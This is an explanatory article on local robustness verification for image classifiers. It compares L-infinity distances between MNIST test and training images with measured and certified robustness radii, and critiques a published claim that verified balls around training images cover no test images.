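# How far adversarial examples and natural test inputs lie from training data in the L-infinity norm, and what that means for local robustness regions

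## Local robustness and the L-infinity distance

A neural network classifier is locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every other input within a small radius. Researchers in neural network verification build programs that can prove this property for a given network, input and radius. Most of their work concerns image classifiers, and most of it measures closeness by the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any single pixel. Each proof covers infinitely many images, but they all lie in a small region around one known image, and people use classifiers on new images. Whether the proofs cover any new images depends on how far the new images lie from the known ones, and on how far the known ones lie from the nearest images that the network labels differently.

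### Pixels and distances

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. The standard example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) also uses. Each MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, each giving a pixel's brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers.

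The L-infinity distance between two such lists x and y is the largest gap between corresponding entries:

‖x − y‖∞ = max over i of |xᵢ − yᵢ|

The images x = (0.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and y = (0.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2) have four pixels each. Their pixels differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so the L-infinity distance between them is the largest difference, 0.2. The distance would still be 0.2 if all four pixels differed by 0.2. Changing only the first pixel of x, from 0.0 to 0.8, would give an image at distance 0.8 from x.

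So the L-infinity distance is small for a faint change spread over the whole image and large for a strong change in one spot. Albarghouthi shows this on a handwritten 7. Shifting every pixel at random by up to 0.2 leaves the image within 0.2 of the original, while adding a small white dot in a black corner puts it at distance 1, the largest value possible. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, can reverse this order. Shifting all 784 pixels by exactly 0.2 gives a distance of 5.6, while turning a single black pixel white gives 1.

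The ball B(x, ε) is the set of all inputs within L-infinity distance ε of x, the reference input. "Ball" is the mathematicians' word, but the shape is a box. Each pixel may move up or down by ε independently of the others, which gives a square for two pixels, a cube for three and a hypercube for 784. Around the four-pixel image x above, with ε = 0.1, the second pixel ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 and the third from 0.3 to 0.5. (The first ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, but a negative brightness means nothing, and only the part of the ball between 0 and 1 contains images.)

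This box shape partly explains why the L-infinity distance dominates the field, a choice made more for computational reasons than because of any theory of how people see images. A verifier can represent the box exactly with one interval per pixel, whereas, as Albarghouthi points out, intervals that contain a Euclidean ball also include points outside it.

### The robustness radius

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a reference input and has the same true class, but that the network classifies differently. For example, a network might label a slightly noisy 7 as a 3, even though it is still plainly a 7. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) formulates the search for an adversarial example as minimising the L-infinity norm of a perturbation v, subject to the network labelling x + v differently from the reference input x.

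A classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε if it gives every x' in the ball ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε the same label as x. The classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so if x has label i, the score for i must exceed the score for every other class j at every point of the ball. For a digit classifier, this gives nine inequalities, each of which must hold at infinitely many points.

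Definitions of local robustness differ on what "the label of x" means. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, compare the network's output at x' with its output at x, so a network can be perfectly robust around an image it misclassifies. Albarghouthi's definition uses the true label instead. The two definitions agree wherever the network classifies x correctly, but a property meant to describe correct behaviour must use the true label.

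Rather than fix ε in advance, one can ask how large it may grow. The robustness radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define it as

ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε gets a different label }

A ball around an input cannot pass verification if it extends beyond the nearest differently labelled input, because it then contains a counterexample. Under the definition of local robustness, any change of label counts, even a correct one made because the picture has become another digit. At radii small enough to leave the picture recognisable, the nearest differently labelled input is an adversarial example.

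Attacks can give upper bounds on the robustness radius ε*, and verifiers can give lower bounds. An attack searches the ball around x, usually guided by the gradients of the network's scores, for an input with a different label. If it finds one at distance 0.17, ε* is at most 0.17. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better search might have succeeded. If a sound verifier proves that the label is constant throughout the ball of radius 0.1, ε* is at least 0.1, and 0.1 is a certified radius for x. Together, these results place ε* between 0.1 and 0.17, and later attacks or proofs can only narrow that range.

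Elsaleh and colleagues close the gap by bisection. They run the verifier at a radius between the two bounds, raise the lower bound if it proves robustness or lower the upper bound if it finds a violating input, and repeat. Nine queries would shrink an initial interval of 0 to 0.4 to less than 0.001 if the verifier resolved them all, but it often does not. On 1,000 MNIST test images and a small network with two layers of 256 neurons, the standard version of their verifier, Marabou, determined the radius to that precision within the time limit for only 160 images. Their improved version, which reuses facts derived in earlier queries, did so for 185.

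Verification queries take the most computation when the perturbation size is close to the robustness radius. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) allows an hour per query and still reports a substantial number of timeouts around the point where the answer changes from robust to not robust. For a given image, verification therefore often gives only an interval that contains the radius.

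### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier's type determines how much of that interval it can close. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a concrete counterexample, while an incomplete verifier may fail to find a proof even when the property holds.

Complete verifiers usually work by branch and bound. Most of the networks they check consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is either active or inactive, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. The verifier picks a neuron whose state varies across the ball, splits the problem into two cases, and computes bounds on the scores in each. If the bounds rule out a change of label, it drops the case; otherwise it splits again. The number of cases can double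 with every undecided neuron, and because the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids this kind of growth on the worst networks.

Incomplete verifiers avoid exhaustive search by replacing each neuron with a simpler, looser description and pushing the whole ball through the network at once. The resulting region is guaranteed to contain every true output, but it also includes some that the network can never produce. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the variant that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron.

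In Albarghouthi's two-class example, suppose the verifier computes an interval of 0.1 to 0.2 for the first class and 0.3 to 0.4 for the second. This proves that the second class wins everywhere in the ball. If the intervals are instead 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.15 to 0.4, the result is inconclusive, because they overlap. The first class might win somewhere in the ball, or the intervals might just be too loose. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a "no" from a complete verifier guarantees that the ball contains an adversarial example, while a "no" from an incomplete verifier is inconclusive.

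Bisection with a complete verifier converges on the robustness radius, while bisection with an incomplete one stops at an underestimate, which *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) calls the approximate robustness radius. The shortfall can rarely be measured, because that requires the exact answer. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) measured it for a network with only three input numbers. The network predicts the motion of a damped pendulum, and they tested whether the predicted energy never rises. A brute-force check on a very fine grid confirmed this property within radius 0.02 for 73.98% of the test points, and their incomplete verifier proved it for 70.00%. At radius 0.06, the gap was 22 percentage points. A low certified radius can therefore reflect the verifier's limits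 as well as the network's lack of robustness.

In practice, the two types are more alike than their definitions suggest, because a complete verifier that runs out of time also gives no answer. The annual competition for these tools allows for timeouts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task as one MNIST image, one ε and one time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

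The survey *SoK* (2020) notes that some complete verifiers are unsound under floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use, and that an adversary can exploit the rounding to fool them. Le and Cao cite a rate of 3% incorrect verdicts on a benchmark built to provoke such errors. Results described as "proved" in this literature are therefore subject to possible errors of this kind.

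Certified radii also vary between trained networks, even when the dataset and design are the same. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, all with a test accuracy of roughly 99.5%. They ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won every competition from 2021 to 2025, on the first 100 test images, with a five-minute limit per image. At radius 0.007 it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks. The average was 81.6% at 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008.

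### Why the regions are balls around data

Ideally, we would prove that the network labels every picture of a 7 as a 7, not just the pictures in a ball around one image. Software verification can check a program that computes factorials against the mathematical definition of a factorial. No comparable definition exists for a handwritten 7 or a photograph of a cat, and Albarghouthi remarks that people use deep learning for these tasks precisely because they cannot write the definition down.

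The obstacle is specifying which inputs the property should cover. For a network that steers an aircraft away from others, an engineer can write down ranges of distance and speed and require the property to hold for every input within them. An engineer can't do the same for the pixel values that make up a 7, because most combinations of 784 brightness values are noise and nobody can state which ones are not.

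Qin and colleagues write that one would ideally verify a property for all "reasonable" inputs, but that it is hard to say what a reasonable input to a digit recogniser is. So they "settle for the following weaker verification": the property must hold in an L-infinity ball around each point of the test set. They assume that inputs close to a test image are also reasonable, because test images are valid samples.

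Geng and colleagues call this practice "data as specification". The labelled examples, each with a ball around it, are the only specification of what the network should do. According to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), nearly all existing work follows this practice. Geng and colleagues accept that the balls are a fair testbed for robustness, but argue that they cover a tiny part of the input space and are too restrictive for unseen test data. They compare the result to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples and little else.

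The practice assumes that every image in a small ball shows the same digit as the centre, which is hardly in doubt at the radii that verifiers handle. Treating the balls together as a description of the digit requires the much stronger assumption that they contain a good share of the 7s people will write in future, and a robustness proof has no bearing on whether they do.

The choice of centre also matters. Qin and colleagues, like Le and Cao, centre their balls on test images, so each test image trivially lies inside its own ball. This is a sensible way to measure a network's robustness. In use, however, a network receives unlabelled images, and the balls available to support its answers are those around examples collected beforehand, typically the training set.

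Two quantities make the question precise. The nearest-training distance of a test input t is its L-infinity distance to the closest training input of any class. Coverage is the share of the natural inputs of a class that fall inside the verified regions for that class. Suppose t does lie inside a verified ball around some training input x. Then

nearest-training distance of t ≤ ‖t − x‖∞ ≤ certified radius of x ≤ robustness radius of x

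If a test input's distance to the nearest training input is greater than the largest robustness radius of any training input, the test input lies outside every ball that a verifier could certify around a training input, however fast or precise the verifier is.

Verified balls around training inputs may not contain the inputs the network is given in use. In the MNIST example that opens Geng and colleagues' paper, the training image closest to the test image is 0.53 away from it and has an adversarial example at distance 0.2, so a verified ball around that training image cannot reach the test image. However, this example covers only one pair of digits.

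## The MNIST comparison and the argument built on it

The MNIST example is part of Geng and colleagues' argument against data as specification. They also plot the distances between images that share a label, and claim that balls around training images cover none of the test set. The example shows that one ball misses one test image, but the paper doesn't contain enough evidence to support the claim about the whole test set.

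### Two distances from one training image

Geng and colleagues use a test image of a 1 whose distance from the closest of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 0.5294. MNIST stores brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so the two images differ by 135 levels in at least one pixel and by no more than that in any other. The network classifies the training image's adversarial example, which is 0.2 (51 levels) away from it, as an 8.

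The 0.5294 would be the same for any classifier because it depends only on the images, but the 0.2 depends on the network. The paper's MNIST experiments use two networks from the 2021 verification competition, with four and six layers of 256 neurons, and a network trained differently would have different adversarial examples.

The 0.2 figure is also only an upper bound on the training image's robustness radius. Geng and colleagues ran Marabou at radius 0.2 once for each of the nine wrong labels, with a limit of ten minutes. It found adversarial examples for the labels 0, 2 and 8 and timed out on the other six. They report no attempt at a smaller radius for this image, so its nearest adversarial example may lie well inside 0.2. That would not be unusual for these networks, since the paper also lists seven queries from the competition's MNIST benchmarks, at radii of 0.05 or less, for which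 an adversarial example was already known. A smaller robustness radius would widen the gap in the example.

In the slides for their July 2023 talk, Geng and colleagues draw the region of radius 0.2 around the test image, with the training image outside it at a distance of 0.53, but the paper's caption places the region around the training image. The argument works only with the caption's version, because the size of a region around the test image doesn't determine whether a region around a training image reaches the test image.

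### The coverage condition

Write ρ(x) for the robustness radius of a training image x. Verified balls can cover a test image t only if at least one training image x of the same class satisfies

‖t − x‖∞ ≤ ρ(x)

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a verifier may certify a smaller radius than ρ(x). It is restricted to the same class because a verified ball around a 7 that contained a 1 would prove that the network misclassifies the 1.

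With this condition, the argument of the paper runs as follows:

1. A verified ball around x contains no input that the network labels differently, so its radius is smaller than the distance from x to any adversarial example.
2. The training image closest to t, call it x₁, has an adversarial example at distance 0.2. Every verified ball around x₁ therefore has a radius below 0.2.
3. The distance from x₁ to t is 0.5294, so no verified ball around x₁ contains t.
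4. Other test images are in the same position as t.
5. So even if someone certified the neighbourhoods of all training images, test images would remain unverified.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound, and they hold for every verifier because the limit comes from the network. This supports the claim by Geng and colleagues that all methods based on data as specification inherit the limitation "regardless of their underlying verification techniques".

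Step 5 doesn't follow from them, even for t alone. To show that t is uncovered, the condition must fail for every training image of a 1, but the example checks only x₁. It doesn't rule out another training image of a 1, x₂, that lies 0.60 from t and has a robustness radius of 0.65. A ball around x₂ could cover t even though x₁ is closer.

The example supports a stronger conclusion about t than steps 1 to 3 draw from it. Because x₁ is the closest training image, all the others are also at least 0.5294 from t. So t is covered only if some training image of a 1 has a robustness radius of at least 0.5294. That radius would be extraordinary, since a ball of radius 0.5 around any image already contains the uniformly grey image. Geng and colleagues don't make this argument; they go directly from the ball around x₁ to the balls around all training images.

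Step 4 is a claim about the other 9,999 test images, which one example can't establish. Geng and colleagues don't say how they picked t, so it could be typical or unusually isolated. Choosing a 1 at least doesn't seem to favour their case. Their plots of Euclidean distance and summed pixel differences show that images of 1s resemble one another much more than images of other digits do. If the same holds for the L-infinity distance, a 1 should be easier to cover than most digits.

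### Distances between images with the same label

For broader evidence, Geng and colleagues computed the L-infinity distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label and plotted the distribution for each digit. A red line on the plot marks 0.05, which they describe as the largest ε in the 2021 competition. They report that the smallest distance between any two images in every class is "significantly larger than 0.05". They conclude that balls around reference inputs are not sufficient to verify test images or other unseen data.

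Judging by its tick labels, the plot shows only distances from 0 to 0.10 and from 0.990 to 1.000. Most pairs would then be almost the maximum distance apart, which requires only one pixel that is black in one image and white in the other. A distance like the example's 0.5294 would fall between these ranges and not appear in the plot.

A test image is covered if just one training image is close enough to it, so the bulk of such a distribution is very weak evidence about coverage. MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per digit. Suppose only one same-label pair in a thousand were closer than 0.3, with these pairs spread evenly over the images. Each test image would then have about six training images of its own class within 0.3, even though 99.9% of the pairs in the plot would be further apart. Coverage therefore has to be measured directly, by finding the distance from each test image to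 its nearest training image.

The smallest distance in each class is more informative. If no two images with the same label are within 0.05 of each other, as the reported minimum indicates, then balls of radius 0.05 around the training images contain no test images of the same class, and coverage at that radius is 0%. This assumes that the plot includes pairs of one training and one test image. The paper says only that the pairs come from the MNIST dataset.

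The radius of 0.05 is a benchmark setting, so the plot does not establish it as the largest radius that can be verified, although Geng and colleagues present the comparison as one between real distances and "maximum verifiable bounds". Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describe the benchmark in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. The team behind VeriNet, one of the competing verifiers, proposed it, with three MNIST networks and 15 randomly sampled test images that the networks classify correctly. Each tool had to check every image at radii 0.03 and 0.05, within two minutes for the smallest network and five for the other two. The report gives no reason for the choice of radii.

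The other image benchmarks in that year's competition used these radii:

| Benchmark | Dataset | Radius | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnistfc | MNIST | 0.03 and 0.05 | 2 or 5 minutes |
| verivital, average pooling | MNIST | 0.02 and 0.04 | 5 minutes |
| verivital, max pooling | MNIST | 0.004 | 7 minutes |
| eran | MNIST | 0.012 or 0.015, by network | 5 minutes |
| marabou-cifar10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.012 and 0.024 | 5 minutes |
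| cifar10_resnet | CIFAR-10 | 0.004 or 0.008, by network | 5 minutes |
| cifar2020 (unscored) | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 or 0.031, by network | 5 minutes |
| oval21 | CIFAR-10 | up to 0.063, set for each image | 12 minutes |

The largest MNIST radius in the table is indeed 0.05, although the rules of oval21 allowed slightly more on CIFAR-10. The MNIST radii vary widely. Two small networks that differ in the type of pooling layer (which condenses neighbouring values into one) got radii of 0.04 and 0.004.

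When the proposers explain their choice of radius, they cite difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team picked 2/255 for one of its networks and 1/255 for the other to make the tasks appropriately hard. For each image, the OVAL verifier team found the largest radius at which a standard attack still failed and the smallest radius at which a fast incomplete method could no longer prove robustness. It then set ε two thirds of the way from the smaller radius to the larger, so that every query would be challenging.

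Radii of this kind are useful for separating strong verifiers from weak ones, which is the competition's purpose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe its goal as comparing methods objectively for scalability and speed. But the largest radius in a benchmark isn't the largest that anyone could verify, and the provable radii for MNIST networks trained to be robust are well above 0.05. The competition's balls are also centred on test images, whereas Geng and colleagues' argument is about balls around training images.

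There is less evidence for the Euclidean half of the comparison. Geng and colleagues say that the largest verifiable bounds are also much smaller than the Euclidean distances between real images. But their Euclidean plot, with a scale marked from 2 to 14, shows no verified radius, and the competition's image benchmarks specified no Euclidean radius. A shift of 0.05 in all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 1.4, and a shift of 0.2 has a length of 5.6, well within the plot's scale. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.2 therefore contains points as far from its centre, in Euclidean distance, as some real digits are from each other. The ball can still exclude those digits, because real digits usually differ by a lot in a few pixels rather than by a little in all of them.

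### The 0% claim

Geng and colleagues make their strongest statement in the paper's introduction, where they say that a specification based on neural activation patterns could cover up to 84% of MNIST test images, compared with "0% when using neighborhoods of training images as the specification".

The 84% is based only on the digit 1, where 959 of the 1,135 test images follow the pattern for that digit. The 0% is not based on a count, because none of the paper's experiments certifies balls around the training set and then checks how many test images fall inside. The sentence also doesn't give a radius or name a network, so it is unclear what the 0% refers to.

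If the neighbourhoods are balls of radius 0.05, the figure follows from the smallest same-label distances, as shown above, and would describe only one benchmark setting. The general argument depends on a different figure, the coverage when each training image has the largest ball that a verifier could prove robust. Calculating this requires information about the robustness radii of all 60,000 training images, but the paper gives an upper bound for only one.

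The missing computation would not have been especially demanding, because showing that coverage is zero doesn't require a verifier at all. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example of training image x at distance u(x). Any verified ball around x must then have a radius below u(x). So a test image t is certainly uncovered if

‖t − x‖∞ ≥ u(x) for every training image x of its class

Checking this takes one successful attack on each training image and about 60 million distances between test and training images of the same class. If every test image met the condition, the 0% figure would be proved for that network, and better verifiers could not change it. Someone would need to run a verifier on the relevant training images only if some test images did not meet the condition, since their coverage would then be an open question.

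Geng and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. In the abstract they call the verified regions "somewhat tight", and in the introduction they write that a test image like the 1 "can hardly be verified" even if someone has certified the neighbourhoods of all training images.

The word "hardly" fits the evidence better than 0%, because it allows for a distant training image with an unusually large radius. But the abstract also contains the claim, with no qualification about how many, that the verified regions "fail to allow verification of test set inputs".

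### How much larger the ball would have to be

The gap between 0.2 and 0.5294 looks far more dramatic as a ratio of volumes. Each side of a ball of radius ε has length 2ε, so its volume in 784 dimensions is (2ε)⁷⁸⁴. The ball that just reaches the test image is therefore larger than the ball of radius 0.2 by a factor of

(0.5294 / 0.2)⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 2.647⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10³³¹

This ignores the limits on pixel values, but they make little difference for MNIST, where most pixels are black. A black pixel can only become brighter, so its range is 0.2 in the small ball and 0.5294 in the large one, and the ratio stays at 2.647. The ratio is lower for some greys but never falls below 1.8, and even an image made up entirely of such greys would give a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰.

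Geng and colleagues make a similar calculation for CIFAR-10. In some cases, adding an activation pattern to the specification let them verify an image at radius 0.12 instead of 0.012. They remark that a tenfold increase in radius makes the input space 10³⁰⁷² times larger, one factor of ten for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. That ratio compares the two full balls, but they verified only the part of the larger ball that follows the pattern.

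Volume is a poor measure of coverage, however, because coverage counts natural images and nearly all of the volume is noise. A random point in the ball of radius 0.5294 around an image of a 1 has independent random noise in each of its 784 pixels and doesn't look like handwriting. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their enlarged regions contain "both garbage and good images". Extending the ball around x₁ from 0.2 to 0.5294 would multiply its volume by 10³³¹ and bring in the test image t, which lies exactly on the edge. Whether it would bring in any other test image depends on where those images are, which can't be determined from the volume.

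A region can also have less volume and cover far more. MNIST digits sit near the middle of the grid, so in the great majority of images all 108 pixels along the outer edge are completely black. Consider the set of all images in which each of those 108 pixels has a brightness of at most one millionth, while the other 676 pixels can take any value. Its volume is 10⁻⁶⁴⁸. A single ball of radius 0.2 around any image has a volume of at least 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, even after the pixel limits have cut it down. The set is therefore smaller than the ball by a factor of at least 10¹⁰⁰, and it contains most of the digits in MNIST. (It is useless as a specification, since it contains digits of all ten classes.)

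## How close the nearest adversarial example is

Geng and colleagues had an upper bound of 0.2 on the robustness radius of one training image, but other researchers have measured or bounded the radius for many more images and networks. On MNIST, their results range from less than 0.01 to more than 0.3, and much of the difference comes from how the networks were trained. CIFAR-10 is far harder. Among the certified training methods compared below, the best one at 8/255 (about 0.03) produces a network that is correct and provably robust on two images in five.

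### One radius, step by step

Suppose an attack on an image of a 7 finds an adversarial example at distance 0.042, and the true robustness radius, which nobody knows yet, is 0.035. Bisection with a complete verifier then proceeds as follows:

| Query | Radius checked | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | proof | 0.0210 to 0.0420 |
| 2 | 0.0315 | proof | 0.0315 to 0.0420 |
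| 3 | 0.0368 | counterexample | 0.0315 to 0.0368 |
| 4 | 0.0341 | proof | 0.0341 to 0.0368 |
| 5 | 0.0354 | counterexample | 0.0341 to 0.0354 |
| 6 | 0.0348 | proof | 0.0348 to 0.0354 |

After six queries the interval is less than 0.001 wide. If a weaker attack had found no adversarial example closer than 0.5, the search would have needed nine queries, so starting with a good attack saves queries.

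If the verifier runs out of time on the fourth query, the interval stays at 0.0315 to 0.0368.

### Exact distances on small networks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this procedure to find adversarial examples that are provably the closest possible. They started from the result of a strong attack, Carlini-Wagner, and bisected with the complete verifier Reluplex until the interval was narrower than 0.001. Reluplex could handle only very small networks at the time, so theirs had three layers of 24 neurons. It was 97% accurate on MNIST. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong labels, they searched for the closest input that the network would give that label, for a total of 90 searches.

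Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. The average distance in those 38 was 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the attack alone. Over all 90 searches, using the closest known example wherever Reluplex timed out, the average was 0.061. These averages cover all nine wrong labels, whereas the robustness radius is the distance to the nearest one. The average robustness radius of the ten images was therefore at most 0.061 and probably considerably smaller.

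The attack came within 12% of the optimum on average, but in many cases the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and random restarts didn't help much. An upper bound from a good attack is therefore usually informative, but for an individual image it can be well above the true distance.

Carlini and colleagues also tested a network of the same design after adversarial training, which repeatedly searches the ball around each training image for the input the network handles worst and trains the network to label it correctly. Across the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those searches, the distance fell, by an average of 12.8%.

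The increase is proved for those images and labels, so no future attack can undo it. That was worth establishing in 2017 and 2018, when new defences rarely lasted. According to Carlini and colleagues, attackers had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. But the proof covers only ten images and a network of 72 hidden neurons.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found a way to handle much larger networks. They express the whole network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU neuron with input z, known to lie between l and u, and output y becomes four inequalities and a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

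y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The inequalities force y = z if a = 1, meaning the neuron is active, and y = 0 if a = 0. A solver can then minimise the distance from x to x', subject to the network giving x' a wrong label. If the solver finishes, the minimum distance is the robustness radius, and no bisection is needed.

The switches make the problem hard, but a neuron that stays active (or inactive) throughout the ball doesn't need one. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds for every neuron, then refine them only where that might remove a switch. In one test, on a convolutional network trained to be robust on MNIST, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image at radius 0.1. It took 58 seconds when they computed the neurons' bounds over all possible images instead of just the ball. With every optimisation enabled, more than half of the images needed no case-splitting.

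For one MNIST classifier, 4.38% of test images have an adversarial example within radius 0.1, counting images that the network gets wrong without any change. The other 95.62% were proved to have none. This was the first time that every test image for an MNIST classifier had been settled at that radius. The result came several years before the 2021 competition, whose largest MNIST radius was half as large.

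### Lower bounds on other networks

Where exact answers are out of reach, researchers report certified radii, which depend on the verifier as well as the network. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, ran five incomplete verifiers on networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve instead of the ReLU's sharp bend. For each network they averaged the largest provable radius over 100 randomly chosen images. These are the averages from the weakest and the strongest verifier on some of the networks:

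| Dataset and network | Weakest verifier | Strongest verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0052 | 0.0063 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 6 layers of 200 | 0.0181 | 0.0297 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 0.0522 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | 0.0685 | 0.1141 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.0212 | 0.0234 |
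| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 3 layers | 0.0311 | 0.0320 |

On the eight-layer MNIST network, the choice of verifier changes the average by two thirds. The choice of network matters more. With the strongest verifier, the largest MNIST average is 18 times the smallest. Replacing the sigmoid neurons of a five-layer convolutional network with tanh neurons, another S-shaped type, cut its average from 0.060 to 0.015. The table contains no upper bounds, so we can't tell how much of these differences comes from real robustness and how much from ease of verification.

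Averages of this kind also don't reflect accuracy, because Wu and colleagues define robustness by the label the network predicts, even if that label is wrong. A small, inaccurate CIFAR-10 network can therefore score better than a large, accurate one.

Combining verifiers can raise the lower bound on the share of robust images, because one proof from any sound verifier is enough. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026), a fairly slow verifier certifies 22% of the images by itself. Running a faster one first and passing on only the images it can't certify raises the share to 36% and cuts the running time from 156 minutes to 72. The upper bound in this example is 48%, so at least 12% of the images remain undecided.

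### How radii vary between images and between networks

The average radius does not show how much the radii vary across images. Coverage depends more on the largest radii than on typical ones, since one large ball is enough to cover a test image.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) study this variation directly in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They use verifiers to find each image's "critical ε", which is its robustness radius up to the precision of the search, and compare the distributions of these values across networks. Adversarial training significantly improves the distributions in most cases, for both training and test images. The result for training images matters here because coverage depends on balls around training images, while most measurements concern test images.

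For most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues tested, the radii don't follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Fitting a log-normal distribution to a few hundred measured radii would therefore be an unreliable way to estimate how many of the 60,000 MNIST training images have exceptionally large ones, and these are the networks for which such an estimate would be most useful. For some networks trained on CIFAR or on images of German traffic signs, complete verification also required so much computation that the radii themselves are imprecise.

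The distributions also differ between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between digits in most of their comparisons on MNIST classifiers. A radius measured around images of 1s may therefore be a poor estimate of the radii around 8s.

Radii also vary between networks that differ only in their random seed. Across Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks, the certified share at radius 0.007 has a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements of 2.04 to 9.85 points that 11 papers on certified robustness claim without confidence intervals, and conclude that those improvements are likely unconvincing.

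Near a radius of 0.007, the average certified share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius, so a difference of 28.9 points between two networks corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in their typical radii. That difference matters a lot when comparing networks at a fixed ε of 0.007, but it hardly affects whether a ball reaches an image half a unit away.

Even the 0.007 is hard to compare with other results, because Le and Cao normalise their images and don't say whether ε applies to pixel values before or after this step. Normalising usually means subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If ε applies after normalisation, 0.007 would be only about 0.002 on the original scale from 0 to 1.

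They repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, reduced to the MNIST format. The networks had to classify whether each image showed frost. The average certified share fell from 77.3% at radius 0.0003 to 39.1% at 0.0009, and the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. On MNIST, the seeds that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with correlations of at least 0.966, but the correlation was as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. A favourable result on the Mars images may therefore depend a good deal on which test images were chosen.

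### Training for provable robustness

Le and Cao's networks were trained only to label their training images correctly, which doesn't reward a large robustness radius. Adversarial training does, as the exact measurements above show, but it doesn't necessarily make the radius easy to prove. Certified training addresses this by including the verifier's bounds in the objective. The simplest version, IBP training, applies interval bound propagation to the ball around each training image and penalises the network when the intervals don't rule out a wrong label.

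Training on intervals alone usually costs accuracy, because they overstate what can go wrong. Recent methods therefore mix the intervals with adversarial training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, present one such method, AD-CERT. It starts from an adversarially trained network, the teacher, and trains a second network of the same design, the student, to minimise

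(1 − α) · KL(teacher's output at x ‖ student's output at x_adv) + α · (interval loss)

x_adv is the image produced by attacking the student near x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities for x_adv are from the teacher's for the clean image x. The interval loss is the IBP penalty. The weight α sets how much provability counts. On MNIST, Melis and colleagues set α to 0.0075 for certification at radius 0.1 and to 0.5 at radius 0.3.

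They compare AD-CERT with six earlier approaches:

- IBP uses the interval loss alone.
- SABR computes the intervals over a smaller box inside the ball, placed around an adversarial point.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. STAPS does the same with the smaller box of SABR.
- MTL-IBP adds up an adversarial loss and an interval loss.
- CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also learns from a teacher, but copies its internal features instead of its class probabilities.
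- SortNet uses a special architecture in which no score can change by more than the L-infinity distance between two inputs. If the winning score leads by m, the label can't change within a distance of m/2, so the proof needs no search.

The table gives their certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at the stated radius:

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
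|---|---|---|---|---|
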